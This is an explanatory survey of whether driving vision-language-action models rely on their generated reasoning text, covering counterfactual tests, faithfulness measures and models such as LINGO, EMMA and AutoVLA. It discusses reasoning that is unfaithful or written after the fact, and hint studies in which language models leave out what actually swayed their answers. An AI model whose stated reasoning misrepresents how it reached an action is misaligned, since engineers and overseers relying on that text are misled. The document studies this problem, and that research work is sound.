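# How Generated Reasoning Is Linked to Driving Actions in Vision-Language-Action Models

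## How a driving model's words and actions can be linked

A vision-language-action (VLA) model for driving is a neural network that takes in camera images, often with text, and produces both language and a planned path for the car. Suppose the cameras show a person stepping onto a crossing. The model writes "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", and the car slows. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) open *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* with this sentence, which they take to imply both that the stated reason contributed to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a cause of the slowing. The scene alone doesn't establish either claim. The network could have planned the braking and written the sentence from the same images, without the words affecting the path.

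The difference matters to developers in practice. NVIDIA, which develops the Alpamayo family of driving models, recommends using the generated reasoning to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action generation, and also uses it in safety validation. An engineer can learn about a failure from the text only if it reflects how the network arrived at the path.

### What goes in and what comes out

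*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common parts of these networks: a vision encoder that turns images into arrays of numbers, a language processor, and an action decoder that produces the driving output. The action decoder is also called a trajectory decoder, planning head or action expert.

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), for example, joins a 32-billion-parameter network for images and language to a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. NVIDIA's example code for planning gives it four recent frames from each of six cameras, some text, and the car's own recent motion (the ego history). It returns reasoning text and a trajectory of 64 future positions, one every 0.1 seconds for the next 6.4 seconds. It can also return a meta-action, a short label such as "yield" or "stop". NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models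 Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a much smaller related model, built to run inside the car. To save computation in routine driving, this model generates reasoning only when the situation needs it, so the rest of the time there is no text on which the trajectory could depend.

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generate them one at a time. At each step, a mechanism called attention lets the model draw on the encoded images, the prompt and the words already written. A model that computes its trajectory after its text can therefore use the text when computing the trajectory. How much it does so depends on training and can't be determined from the architecture.

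To compare two trajectories, researchers mostly use average displacement error (ADE), the distance between the two planned positions at each time step, averaged over the steps. For H steps with positions w_k and w′_k,

ADE = (1/H) · Σ_k ‖w_k − w′_k‖

If one trajectory holds 10 metres per second for 6.4 seconds and another brakes evenly from that speed to a halt within four seconds, they end 44 metres apart and the average displacement error (ADE) between them is about 16.5 metres. Passing a traffic cone on the left instead of the right may give an ADE of only a metre or two, although the manoeuvres are opposites. ADE measures the average distance between two paths, so a reader still has to check whether the manoeuvre changed.

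ADE can measure a model's accuracy by comparing its trajectory with a recorded human drive. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of reasoning in driving models, that this can penalise a different path that would have been just as safe. Manalu and colleagues instead compare two trajectories from the same model, before and after a change to its input, so that ADE measures the effect of the change rather than error.

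Scoring against a recorded drive is an open-loop test. NVIDIA points out that if the model plans a lane change, a neighbouring car in the recording may continue on its original path instead of reacting. In a closed-loop test, a simulator carries out each planned action, renders what the cameras would see next, and queries the model again, so mistakes can build up. The two tests can give different results. Alpamayo 2 Super and the older Alpamayo 1.5 Nano are almost level in open loop, at 0.911 and 0.916 metres for the best of six sampled trajectories. In NVIDIA's closed-loop simulator, where higher is better, they score 1.50 ± 0.13 and 1.37 ± 0.10, though the margins overlap. Both tests score only the driving, so a model could do well on either even if its trajectory decoder never used the reasoning text.

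### Three causal structures

Let X stand for everything the model receives, chiefly the images, T for the reasoning text and A for the action, here the trajectory. At least three arrangements of causes can put matching words beside a manoeuvre:

- Shared cause: X → T and X → A.
- Mediation: X → T → A, usually with a direct path X → A as well.
- Text written from the action: X → A → T.

When the words and the action share a cause, a pedestrian in the image leads the model to generate the sentence and, separately, to brake. Tang and colleagues describe driving architectures like this, in which the text and trajectory come from the same visual features and the trajectory makes no explicit use of the text. Under mediation, the network uses the text as one of its inputs when computing the trajectory. The images normally also influence the trajectory directly, because a trajectory decoder that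 receives the text usually still has access to the images.

The last structure is easy to find in practice. NVIDIA offers Alpamayo 2 Super as an automatic labeller that writes reasons for driving clips, and by default the labeller receives the path that the car went on to take. If a clip has no recorded future, the example code has the model plan a trajectory first, then passes it to the labelling step as though it were observed motion. The text is likely to fit the path because the path was one of its inputs. Editing the text cannot change the path, because the path is set before the text is written.

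These arrows describe a single planning step. Once the car moves, its action changes the next images, and therefore the next text, whatever the model's internal structure.

The analysis comes from work on language models. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the causal links between the instruction, the written reasoning and the answer. They distinguished a causal chain, a common cause, a full connection (both instruction and reasoning affect the answer) and isolation (neither does). They observe that a model that generates tokens from left to right can use the full connection, but may use any subset of its causal links on a given task. They call a model's behavior "reasoning" when the answer comes from the written steps and "explaining" when the steps follow from a latent belief about the answer.

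*Correlation or Causation* (Fu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis on later models and found that models with similar accuracy can differ in how much their answers depend on the written steps. On addition problems, GPT-4 got 99.8% right and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, got 99.6%. When the researchers put randomised content into the steps, GPT-4 still scored 99.4%, so its answers had hardly used them, whereas DeepSeek-R1 fell to 27.8%. On multiplication, GPT-4 also fell, from 81.6% to 4.0%. The dependence on written steps thus varies with the task as well as the model, and Fu and colleagues think the real behaviour of a language model is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining. A driving model could likewise use its text at a confusing junction but not on an empty road.

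### Why coming first is not enough

Many driving models generate the text before the trajectory, and it is tempting to conclude that the text must then matter. The probability of an action given the inputs is

p(A | X) = Σ_T p(T | X) · p(A | T, X)

The overall probability of an action is the sum, over every text the model might write, of the probability of writing that text times the probability of the action given that text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) writes a driving policy as the same product of two factors. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives the sum, as an integral, for language models in general.

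Now suppose the trajectory decoder ignores the text. Then p(A | T, X) = p(A | X) for every T, and the factor no longer varies with T, so it moves outside the sum:

p(A | X) = p(A | X) · Σ_T p(T | X) = p(A | X)

The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so the remaining sum is 1 and the text drops out of the formula. The text had no effect on the action, even though it was generated first and the decoder could read it. The factorisation is an identity of probability theory that holds for any pair of outputs, so it cannot by itself show that one causes the other.

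The words "for every T" include text the model would not write on its own. A model that sees a pedestrian may never write "the road is clear", so ordinary drives contain no evidence of how its trajectory decoder would respond to that text. To find out, an experimenter has to set the text to t instead of letting the model generate it, an intervention written do(T = t) in causal analysis. This experiment is unusually well controlled in a neural network because the experimenter can change only the text and keep the images, ego history and random seed the same.

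### One hundred scenes

Take 100 recorded scenes, of which 40 call for a stop and 60 for driving on. Three models handle all of them correctly. In every scene each model's text names the manoeuvre that its trajectory then carries out, so all three show 100% agreement between words and action. (Text and action drawn independently in the same 40:60 proportions would agree in about 52 scenes, since 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Full agreement does show a link of some kind.)

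An experimenter now replaces every text with its opposite, so "stop" becomes "drive on" and vice versa. Everything else stays the same, and each model recomputes its trajectory.

| Model | Agreement with its own text | Trajectories changed by the opposite text | Agreement with the opposite text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | 100 of 100 | 0 | 0 of 100 |
| Mediated | 100 of 100 | 100 | 100 of 100 |
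| Mixed | 100 of 100 | 15 | 15 of 100 |

Before the replacement, the models had produced identical texts and trajectories, so no statistic computed from these could have distinguished the models. They differ only in how they respond to texts they would not have generated.

The mixed model is the realistic case, but its 15 changes could be distributed in different ways. They may occur at the same rate in both groups, with 6 among the 40 stops and 9 among the 60 others, or all 15 may be among the stops. In the second case, a mistaken "drive on" would make the car drive through 37.5% of the places where it should stop, while a mistaken "stop" would never make it brake.

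The table does not rank the models by safety. The mediated model drives into the crossing whenever its text is mistaken, and a designer might want the images to override a sentence that plainly contradicts them. Reversed text also creates a conflict between text and images that may never have occurred in training. Tang and colleagues ask for two safeguards in such experiments. The edited reasoning should remain a valid and plausible input, and the expected change should be in manoeuvre or yielding behaviour, since a sentence rarely determines exact positions. A model that does not respond to absurd text might still respond to plausible text in an ambiguous scene, so a null result is stronger evidence when the edits are plausible.

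### Agreement, dependence, presence effects and faithfulness

Agreement means that the stated manoeuvre matches the planned trajectory. An observer can check it from the model's outputs alone, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) treats it as something to monitor while the car is driving. The check takes some work because the text often describes a manoeuvre relative to the scene ("pass the truck"), while a trajectory is only a list of positions. All three structures can produce agreement, and developers can also reward it during training.

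Foutter and colleagues divide the model's text into a scene description, a justification and a meta-action, and test five links for consistency, including whether the description fits the camera view and whether the trajectory carries out the justification. If every step produced the next, a perfect judge would find all five links consistent, so an inconsistency is evidence that some step did not produce the next. Consistency does not prove that the text produced the trajectory, because a model can write a fully consistent text and compute its trajectory by a route that bypasses it.

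Dependence means that changing the meaning of the text, with all other inputs fixed, changes the trajectory. The reversal in the 100 scenes measures this, and *CausalDriveBench* (2026) calls reasoning that fails such a test "ornamental". Dependence comes in degrees, and Foutter and colleagues set a much stricter standard, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. Overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn, and there must be no remaining channel through which the images could restore the old path. The mediated model meets this standard, while the mixed model fails it even though its text has some influence.

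A presence effect is a change in the trajectory caused by deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless tokens, regardless of what the text said. Suppose the shared-cause model plans a stop whenever the text slot is empty. Deleting all 100 texts then changes the trajectories in all 60 drive-on scenes, but reversing the texts still changes none. A network might react to an empty slot because its training never included one, or because it loses the extra computation steps that even blank tokens provide. Manalu and colleagues distinguish presence effects from effects of meaning by testing deletion and filler separately from edits to the meaning. They also subtract the change caused by a paraphrase, since a decoder may react a little to any new wording.

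The distinction matters when reading older results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a test that replaces all of a language model's reasoning with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. A changed answer shows that something in the reasoning's position affected the answer. The quirky shared-cause model would pass this test in 60 of 100 scenes.

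An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the action. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. For example, a component that learns from human-written explanations to explain another model's decisions will tend to produce plausible text, with no guarantee that it is faithful. They therefore argued that human ratings of an explanation's quality cannot measure its faithfulness, and that a design needs the same testing as any other even if its makers call it inherently interpretable. The warning about ratings applies to driving, where evaluators commonly compare the text with reference answers and, separately, the trajectory with a recorded drive. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought strict faithfulness was nearly unattainable and wanted researchers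 to measure degrees of it for particular tasks and kinds of input.

Under their definition, a text can be faithful without causing the action. A separate reporter that accurately read out the planner's internal state would qualify, although Foutter and colleagues' mechanistic version would exclude it. The shared-cause model's sentence about the pedestrian could therefore still be right about why the car braked. But the match between the sentence and the braking doesn't establish that, and someone would have to examine the planner itself to find out.

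Dependence is not sufficient either, because the text may be false. A model might mistake a shadow for a pedestrian, write that it will slow for the pedestrian, and slow because of what it wrote. Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish grounding, meaning whether the reasoning fits the scene, from whether the action relies on the reasoning. The action may also depend on only part of the text. In "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, so I will slow down", the trajectory decoder might respond only to "slow down", and then replacing the pedestrian with a red light in the text would not change the path. Reversing the manoeuvre, as in the 100 scenes, would not reveal this because it tests only the announced decision, not the stated reason.

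A text can also be true, have its full effect, and still leave out what mattered most. Researchers disagree about how harshly to judge such omissions. Many tests of language models add a hint to a question, such as that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the answer but the text never mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava found that at least 80% of texts failed by this rule. They object that the text may simply be incomplete, because written reasoning has to compress a computation spread across a whole network. Repeated sampling partly supports their objection. Within 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in close to 90% of cases, but two others did so in less than half, and the models hardly ever mentioned hints placed in metadata.

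They also found that reasoning which never mentions the hint can still carry part of its influence to the answer. Similarly, the brake lights of a car ahead could lead a driving model to write that it is slowing for a pedestrian, and that sentence could then make the car slow down. The pedestrian is there and the sentence did cause the braking, but a passenger who read it would wrongly think the car would have kept its speed if the pedestrian had not been there.

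## Commentary generated beside the driving model

Commentary is explanatory text that has no influence on the driving. A separate branch or network generates the text, and the trajectory decoder never receives it. The best-known example is LINGO-1, which Wayve launched in September 2023 and followed within months with LINGO-2, a model that generates both text and driving actions.

### LINGO-1

LINGO-1 takes driving video, with or without a question, and returns only text. It can describe a scene, give reasons for a manoeuvre, and answer questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Wayve's launch announcement, *Robot car talk* (2023), calls it an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning that its output does not affect how the car drives.

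According to Dickson's (2024) magazine feature, LINGO-1's training data came from Wayve's expert drivers, who talked while they drove on British roads. They used the short phrases of driving instructors, such as "slowing down for a lead vehicle", and followed a protocol meant to keep their words relevant and matched to their actions. Wayve then synchronised the phrases with the camera images and a record of the car's low-level driving actions. Because the human who made each driving decision also gave the reason for it, LINGO-1 learned what a trained human would say about human driving. The Decoder's *Knight Rider Lite* (2023) put LINGO-1's accuracy at about 60% of a human's.

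When Wayve introduced LINGO-2 in April 2024, it wrote that LINGO-1's commentary had not been integrated with the driving model, so actual driving decisions had not informed it. Wayve's early descriptions of LINGO-1 had suggested a closer connection. In the launch announcement, the company promised answers about what had affected "its driving decisions". By the 2024 account, the two models shared only the video. That account leaves open whether both started from the same pretrained image encoder, but sharing an encoder would not have given LINGO-1 the path the driving model had chosen. If the driving model braked for a shadow while a cyclist was nearby, LINGO-1 would probably name the cyclist as the reason.

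At that stage, feeding the generated text into the driving policy was still a plan. *Autonomous Driving Trinity* (Mao, 2023) treats a diagram from Wayve's original post, in which an arrow runs from the reasoning to the driving policy, as a proposal for a future closed-loop system.

In November 2023 Wayve added a feature it called "show and tell" to LINGO-1, which James (2023) covered in *Wayve adds referential segmentation 'show and tell' capability to LINGO-1 VLAM*. The model highlighted objects in the image while it answered in text, so a reader could check that a hazard in the text corresponded to something on the road, which helps to catch invented objects. But the commentary model produces both the text and the highlighting, and both can be right about the scene when the driving model has responded to something else.

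Wayve's next language project, *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also focused on whether answers about a scene are true. It released 419,000 annotations on 28,000 short driving videos, along with an automatic judge of truthfulness. GPT-4V, then a leading vision-language model, answered 59.6% of the questions truthfully, compared with 96.6% for humans. A perfect score would show that a model understands driving video, but not why any particular driving model acted as it did.

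### Which intervention is informative

In a commentary design, the driving model computes internal features h from the input X, and the trajectory is A = f(h). The commentary generator produces the text T = g(X) or, if it has access to the driving model, T = g(X, h, A). Because f does not take the text as input, replacing the text cannot change that step's trajectory. The text can still affect later steps through people, for example if a passenger hears the commentary and takes the wheel.

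The reverse experiment is informative. The researcher keeps the images fixed, alters h so that the model plans to stop instead of driving on, and checks whether the text changes. It cannot change if the commentator sees only the video, but it might if the commentator reads h, in which case the text carries information about the planner that the video does not contain. For example, if the driving model fails to detect a pedestrian, a video-only commentator may well write that the car is slowing for the pedestrian even as it accelerates. A commentator that reads the model's detections may leave the pedestrian out, which would point an engineer to a fault in perception.

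### Aligning attention with the controller

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, had tried to tie an explainer to a controller five years before LINGO-1. They separated introspective explanations, based on a system's internal state, from rationalisations, which justify its behaviour afterwards. Their controller divides each camera frame into 240 regions and gives each region i a weight α_i, with the weights adding up to 1. It then predicts acceleration and change of course from a weighted average of the regions' features x_i, along with the car's recent motion:

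y = Σ_i α_i · x_i

A region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to y, so the weights show roughly which parts of the image the controller could have used.

The researchers trained this controller first, froze it, and then trained a second network to write a description and a reason. In the version with strong alignment, the text network receives the controller's own averages y and has no other view of the scene. In the version with weak alignment it computes its own weights, and a penalty during training pulls them towards the controller's:

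L_a = λ_a · Σ_t Σ_i α^c_{t,i} · (log α^c_{t,i} − log α^j_{t,i})

Here α^c are the controller's weights at time t, α^j are the text network's, and λ_a sets the strength of the penalty. The double sum is zero when the two maps are identical. If the controller put 0.8 of its weight on a traffic light and 0.2 elsewhere, and the text network did the reverse, one frame would add about 0.83 to the sum. A third version had no alignment. All three versions also received the predicted acceleration and course, so even the unaligned text was based partly on the action.

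Three human judges then rated the reasons for 250 video intervals. A majority accepted 66.0% of the reasons with weak alignment, 64.0% with none and 62.4% with strong alignment. Neighbouring results differ by only four or five intervals, and each percentage has a sampling error of about three points, so the ratings do not establish a ranking. Alignment had a clearer advantage on CIDEr-D, an automatic measure of similarity to human-written reasons, with scores of 69.5 for weak, 66.1 for strong and 62.0 for none.

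Neither measure tests whether a stated reason was the controller's actual reason. The reference reasons came from online workers who watched videos of human drivers and imagined themselves as driving instructors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons are themselves observers' rationalisations. The resulting dataset, BDD-X, is still in use, and *X-Blocks* (2026) analyses 16,392 of its explanations.

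Attention alignment restricts the text network to roughly the places that the controller weighted, but it does not determine what information either network uses from those places. If a red light and a braking car fall in the same region, the controller may respond to the brake lights while the text mentions the traffic light. A heavily weighted region may also have no effect on the output. Kim and Canny found in earlier work that filtering out such regions removed about 60% of the highly weighted pixels, but Kim and colleagues left that step for future work.

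### Sharing features and reading the plan

*ADAPT* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses one video encoder for two output branches. One branch writes two sentences, on what the car is doing and why, and the other predicts the car's speed and course. The branches are trained together on the sum of their errors, but either can run alone afterwards. The text branch receives nothing from the control branch, so the network could write "the car stops" while predicting a rising speed.

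Training the branches together raised the CIDEr score of the reasons from 89.7 to 102.6. When Jin and colleagues instead gave the control signals to a text-only network as an extra input, the score reached 97.2. Joint training also cut the speed error from 3.4 to 2.5 metres per second and left the course error almost unchanged. Language can improve driving predictions even in a parallel design, because the human-written sentences help shape the encoder's weights during training. The control branch does not receive the sentences that the model generates while driving. *Comparative study of adapting pre-trained models for driving behavior video captioning* (2026) cites ADAPT as its direct motivation.

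In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) went further by giving the language model the driving model's intermediate results. They used two existing driving networks, UniAD and VAD, which detect objects, predict their motion and plan a path. They froze the driving network and trained a module to pass its overhead map of the scene, tracked objects, predicted motions and planned path to the language model. Training included questions about these results, such as how many cars the network had detected or which positions it planned to reach. The correct answers came from the driving network, whereas the other systems learned only from human descriptions and recorded drives.

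The researchers tested the connection by comparing the position stated in the text with the position planned for two seconds ahead. The average gap was 2.98 with access to the intermediate results and 10.12 without it (the paper gives no unit, but these networks plan in metres). ADAPT's text generator, adapted to the same task, had a gap of 13.07. Access to the planner's results therefore made the text match the plan much more closely, though an error of about three metres is large for a language model that has the planned path among its inputs.

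This evidence covers quantities such as positions and speeds, but the language model still learned to give reasons from human explanations, written for 34,000 frames of recorded driving. In one published example, the car has stopped near a parked truck, and the text gives the reason "to keep a safe distance" without mentioning the truck. The features may also contain information that the planner never used but the language model can pick up. When Ding and colleagues removed the planned path from the inputs, accuracy at naming the correct driving command fell only from 83.0% to 79.1%. The scene alone was enough for most of the correct answers, as one would expect when text and action share a cause.

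### One network, two parallel outputs

A single model can generate text and a trajectory in parallel, without basing the trajectory on the text. *OmniDrive* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a project led from NVIDIA, connects a camera encoder to a large language model that answers questions about the road and plans a path. Manalu and colleagues considered it for their text-replacement experiments but left it out because its planning head is "not conditioned on the reasoning output", so the explanation and the path are separate outputs based on the same encoded scene.

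To create training data, Wang and colleagues simulated alternative manoeuvres in recorded scenes, checked them for collisions and traffic violations, and had GPT-4 turn the results into questions and answers. In their example of a planning question, the answer lists the vehicle's future positions, then explains why they are safe. A model that generated text in that order would have fixed the path before it wrote the explanation.

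OmniDrive also benefited from language during training. In one version that received the car's own motion as input, adding the questions and answers reduced the average open-loop planning error from 0.66 to 0.40 metres. Without that input, the error fell only from 2.43 to 2.34 metres.

### The case for keeping them apart

The main advantage of generating commentary separately is that errors in the commentary don't affect the driving. Language models sometimes describe objects that are not there, and Wayve acknowledged that LINGO-1 did too. If a commentary model wrongly generates "the road is clear", the car still brakes for whatever the planner has detected, whereas a car whose trajectory depended on the text might not.

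A team can also add commentary to a driving model that it has already tested. Ding and colleagues did not change the driving network's weights, so its trajectories and any earlier test results stay the same. This is no longer guaranteed if developers alter the driving model to improve the explanations. Kim and colleagues obtained better explanations when they forced the controller to focus its attention on fewer regions, but at the setting they used for the human ratings, the controller's average error in acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 metres per second squared.

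Speed is the other practical argument. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, the VAD version of Hint-AD took 0.12 seconds to plan and another 1.65 seconds to write an explanation of average length. At 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour), a car travels 1.8 metres during planning, but it would travel about 27 metres if the trajectory had to wait for the full text. Generating the text in parallel avoids that wait, provided that the two processes do not compete for the same chip. The commentary still arrives late, because the driving network could have replanned 13 times before the text is complete, and the manoeuvre it describes may already be over.

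## Reasoning text and trajectory in one token sequence

Some driving models use a single language model that writes the reasoning text and then continues the same sequence with motion tokens. The trajectory can therefore depend on the text, which would be impossible if a separate branch wrote the commentary. But every motion token also has direct access to the images and the ego history, so the network can plan the same path without using the text.

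### From words to motion

An autoregressive model generates one token at a time and adds each new token to the input for the next. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, describe a driving model of this kind from the University of California, Los Angeles. It outputs language tokens followed by action tokens, and the probability of each output token x_i is

p(x_i | x_<i, C, I, S)

Here x_<i is all the output so far, C is the camera images, I is the navigation instruction and S is the car's state. The same network generates both the reasoning text and the trajectory, using the same formula.

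Attention controls how much each position takes from the earlier ones. At position i the network computes a query vector q_i and compares it with a key vector k_j at every position j up to i. With vectors of length d, the weight on position j is

w_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The network then sums a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to these weights, and repeats this in every layer. The sum stops at position i, so no token can use a later one. The same formula applies to every earlier position, whether it holds a word, part of an image or a past speed.

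Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a crossing ahead of a car. The car's last three speeds, measured half a second apart, were 10, 9 and 8 metres per second. Each action token covers a further half second.

| Part of the sequence | Content | Earlier parts it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images, "go straight", speeds of 10, 9 and 8 m/s | None |
| Reasoning | "A pedestrian is entering the crosswalk." | Input |
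| Decision | "Slow down." | Input, reasoning |
| Action token 1 | 3.75 m forward | Input, reasoning, decision |
| Action token 2 | 3.25 m forward | All of the above |

If the network uses the reasoning text, the pedestrian in the image makes the first sentence likely, that sentence makes "slow down" likely, and "slow down" makes a short first step likely. The network could instead predict the first action token directly from the pedestrian in the image, without using the text. It may not even need the pedestrian, because the car has been losing 1 metre per second every half second and will cover exactly 3.75 metres in the next step if that continues. The second action token can also continue the pattern set by the first. The output is the same whichever of these the network used.

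A model can also attend to the words without using their meaning. The network computes the vectors at a word's position from that word and everything before it, so the vectors at "slow" may also encode the pedestrian's distance, which the word does not express. A trajectory that relied on this extra information could show a presence effect without depending on the meaning of the text.

### What the order rules out

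If the model generates the action tokens before the text, the text cannot influence that action and can only report it, as in NVIDIA's automatic labeller. The report may be accurate, since the model can use the finished trajectory when generating the text. The text could also influence a later step if developers fed it back in as input.

Putting the text first removes this barrier, but the trajectory can still depend little on the text, and the network's internal features may already determine the manoeuvre before it generates the first word.

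### LINGO-2

LINGO-2, which Wayve introduced in April 2024, generates commentary and the driving trajectory. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, a vision model turns camera images into tokens, which an autoregressive language model receives along with information such as the current speed and the route. A controller then carries out the planned trajectory. The car followed a route, changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights. Automotive World's *Driving with Language*, which carries Wayve's announcement, calls LINGO-2 the first vision-language-action model tested on public roads.

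Wayve's announcement names both outputs but not the order in which the model generates them. IoT World Today reports that the model predicts a trajectory and then produces commentary, which would make the commentary a report of the trajectory. But this is a journalist's paraphrase and weak evidence about token order. Zhou and colleagues list LINGO-2 among models that need another decoder to turn their action tokens into a path, which adds further uncertainty. Based on the public description, the commentary could influence the trajectory, report it, or only share its causes.

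Wayve also presented language as a way for people to control the car, and said that LINGO-2 would "help explain and determine driving behavior". A model could turn left whenever a passenger asks, because the instruction is part of its input, and still make no use of the commentary it generates about why it is turning. Success with instructions therefore shows that language can affect the driving, but not that the commentary does. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later project involving Wayve, explicitly aimed to align language and action.

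### EMMA

*EMMA* (Hwang, Xu et al., 2024) describes a model that Waymo built from Google's Gemini. The model represents everything except the camera images as ordinary text, including the trajectory. In one published example, the prompt contains an instruction to go straight and the car's recent positions, velocities and accelerations. The answer is a list of 25 points covering five seconds, in metres forward and sideways, beginning "0.83, 0.01 and 1.72, 0.01". Writing numbers as text takes more tokens than a special vocabulary would, but lets the model reuse more of what it learned in pretraining.

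In this example, extrapolating from the ego history closely matches EMMA's trajectory at first but not later. The last recorded speed is 3.98 metres per second and the last acceleration is 0.34 metres per second squared. At constant acceleration, the car would be 0.80 metres ahead after a fifth of a second, and EMMA predicts 0.83. After five seconds it would be about 24 metres ahead, but EMMA predicts 31.8, so the later points must reflect something else, such as the images or driving patterns learned in training.

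In the version with reasoning, EMMA writes a four-part rationale before the trajectory:

- a description of the scene, such as the weather and the road
- the critical objects and their coordinates, such as "pedestrian at [9.01, 3.22]"
- what those objects are doing and may do next
- a meta-action from a list of 12, such as "Brake, then keep low speed"

Automated tools generated the rationales for training. A simple rule set the meta-action (the stated manoeuvre) by comparing the car's speed at the current moment, one second later and three seconds later in the recorded drive. Because the meta-action was derived from the recorded trajectory, the two match in the training data. When the model is driving, it has no recorded future and must predict the meta-action from its inputs.

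Adding the full rationale improved planning by 6.7% on Waymo's internal data. On their own, the scene description made no difference, the critical objects improved planning by 1.5%, and the meta-action improved it by 3.0%. Objects and meta-action together gave 5.7%, and adding the behaviour description raised this to 6.7%. In another comparison, reasoning reduced the error at five seconds from 0.681 to 0.664 metres. In a version first trained on Waymo's much larger internal dataset, it reduced the error from 0.610 to 0.543 metres.

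Hwang and colleagues also found that generating the trajectory before the rationale made no significant difference to quality once training had converged, though they give no figures. They suggest a model could therefore output the trajectory first and stop there when time is short. The finding also makes it less clear that these gains come from EMMA using its rationale when it plans.

A trajectory generated before the rationale cannot have used it. If that trajectory is as good as one generated after the rationale, the model does not need to read its rationale to plan that well, and much of the gain from adding rationales probably comes from how training on them changes the network's weights. The text-first version may still use its text, because two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

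Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the explanation will be consistent with the driving output, although they often found that it was. EMMA also handles at most four frames at a time, cannot use lidar or radar, and needs computationally demanding sensor simulation for closed-loop tests. The model itself needs so much computing power that it is hard to run inside a car. The researchers built a faster version that plans three times a second, partly by leaving out the reasoning.

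### AutoVLA

AutoVLA uses a vocabulary of movements instead of EMMA's written coordinates. Zhou and colleagues built it by selecting 2,048 half-second pieces of recorded vehicle motion that differed from one another by at least 5 centimetres. Each piece became an action token that specifies forward movement, sideways movement and change of heading. Ten tokens in sequence make a five-second trajectory. Converting recorded paths into these tokens introduced an average error of 1.8 centimetres.

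The researchers also trained a version that output its path as numbers instead of action tokens. It scored 71.3 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that combines safety, progress and comfort, compared with 80.5 for the version with action tokens. The action tokens also cut the running time from 7.65 to 3.95 seconds.

AutoVLA starts its answer with either a short fixed phrase indicating that no reasoning is needed or a phrase that introduces a longer analysis. Zhou and colleagues trained the model on examples of both modes, which they call fast and slow thinking. Fast answers contain no scene-specific reasoning that could affect the trajectory. They took 1.1 seconds on average, while slow answers took 10.5, so the five seconds a slow answer's trajectory covers would have passed before the answer was ready.

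RL post-training then encouraged the model to reason less often. The reward is the driving score, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus a penalty for a text of length L:

penalty = 0.3 / (1 + e^(−0.002 · (L − 400)))

The penalty is about 0.09 for a very short text and 0.19 for a 700-token text. Long reasoning is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the driving score by about 0.10, or ten points out of 100. After this training, the NAVSIM score rose from 80.5 to 89.1 and the running time fell by two thirds.

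Reasoning that the model still generates despite the penalty may be useful, but this doesn't show that its meaning matters, because a long text also gives the network more computation before it acts. The reward has no term for whether the words match the trajectory.

### Why training leaves the other route open

In supervised fine-tuning, AutoVLA learns to predict every token of the example answers, with an additional loss for the action tokens:

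L_action = −(1/T) · Σ log p(a_t | l, a_<t, C, I, S)

Here l is the reasoning text, a_t the action token at step t, and T the number of action tokens. Without this additional loss, ten action tokens after 390 text tokens would have only 2.5% of the weight in the average loss. The loss falls whenever the model gives the correct movement a higher probability, whether it used information from the words, the images, the car's state or the earlier movements. During training, those earlier movements come from the recorded drive and are always correct.

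For an ideal predictor, the most that reading the text can reduce the expected loss at step t is the conditional mutual information

I(a_t ; l | a_<t, C, I, S)

The conditional mutual information between the reasoning text and the next movement, given the other inputs, measures how much information the text provides about the movement beyond what those inputs provide. It is zero if the images and history determine both the text and the movement. Real networks are not ideal predictors, so the text may still help by making information in the images easier to use.

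Zhou and colleagues gave the model that wrote AutoVLA's reasoning examples the correct driving action as a hint. The resulting text can contain information about the recorded action that the images do not, so training somewhat favored using the text but did not require it. Manalu and colleagues point out that editing AutoVLA's reasoning directly changes the context for its action tokens, yet edits that changed the reasoning's meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras.

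### Evidence for the route around the words

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai et al., 2025) trained a general vision-language model on about 50,000 recorded scenes to write reasoning followed by a trajectory, then measured what the trajectory tokens attended to. In the final layer, 27.0% of their attention went to text giving the car's state, history and navigation, 19.4% to the generated reasoning and only 1.8% to the images. Most of the rest went to other text. The reasoning tokens gave the images 11.5% of their attention, so the reasoning drew on the scene much more than the trajectory did.

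Attention weights do not measure influence, but the researchers also retrained the model with different inputs. The closed-loop scores below are for a three-second horizon.

| Training | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| Images, reasoning, car's state, history and navigation | 92.38 |
| Without reasoning | 92.60 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.54 |
| With images and reasoning, but without state, history or navigation | 79.19 |

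A model given no images did as well as one given all the inputs, so the car's own motion must often have been enough for a good score on the recorded scenes. Manalu and colleagues object that the models were trained separately, so comparing them cannot establish whether the model that writes reasoning uses it.

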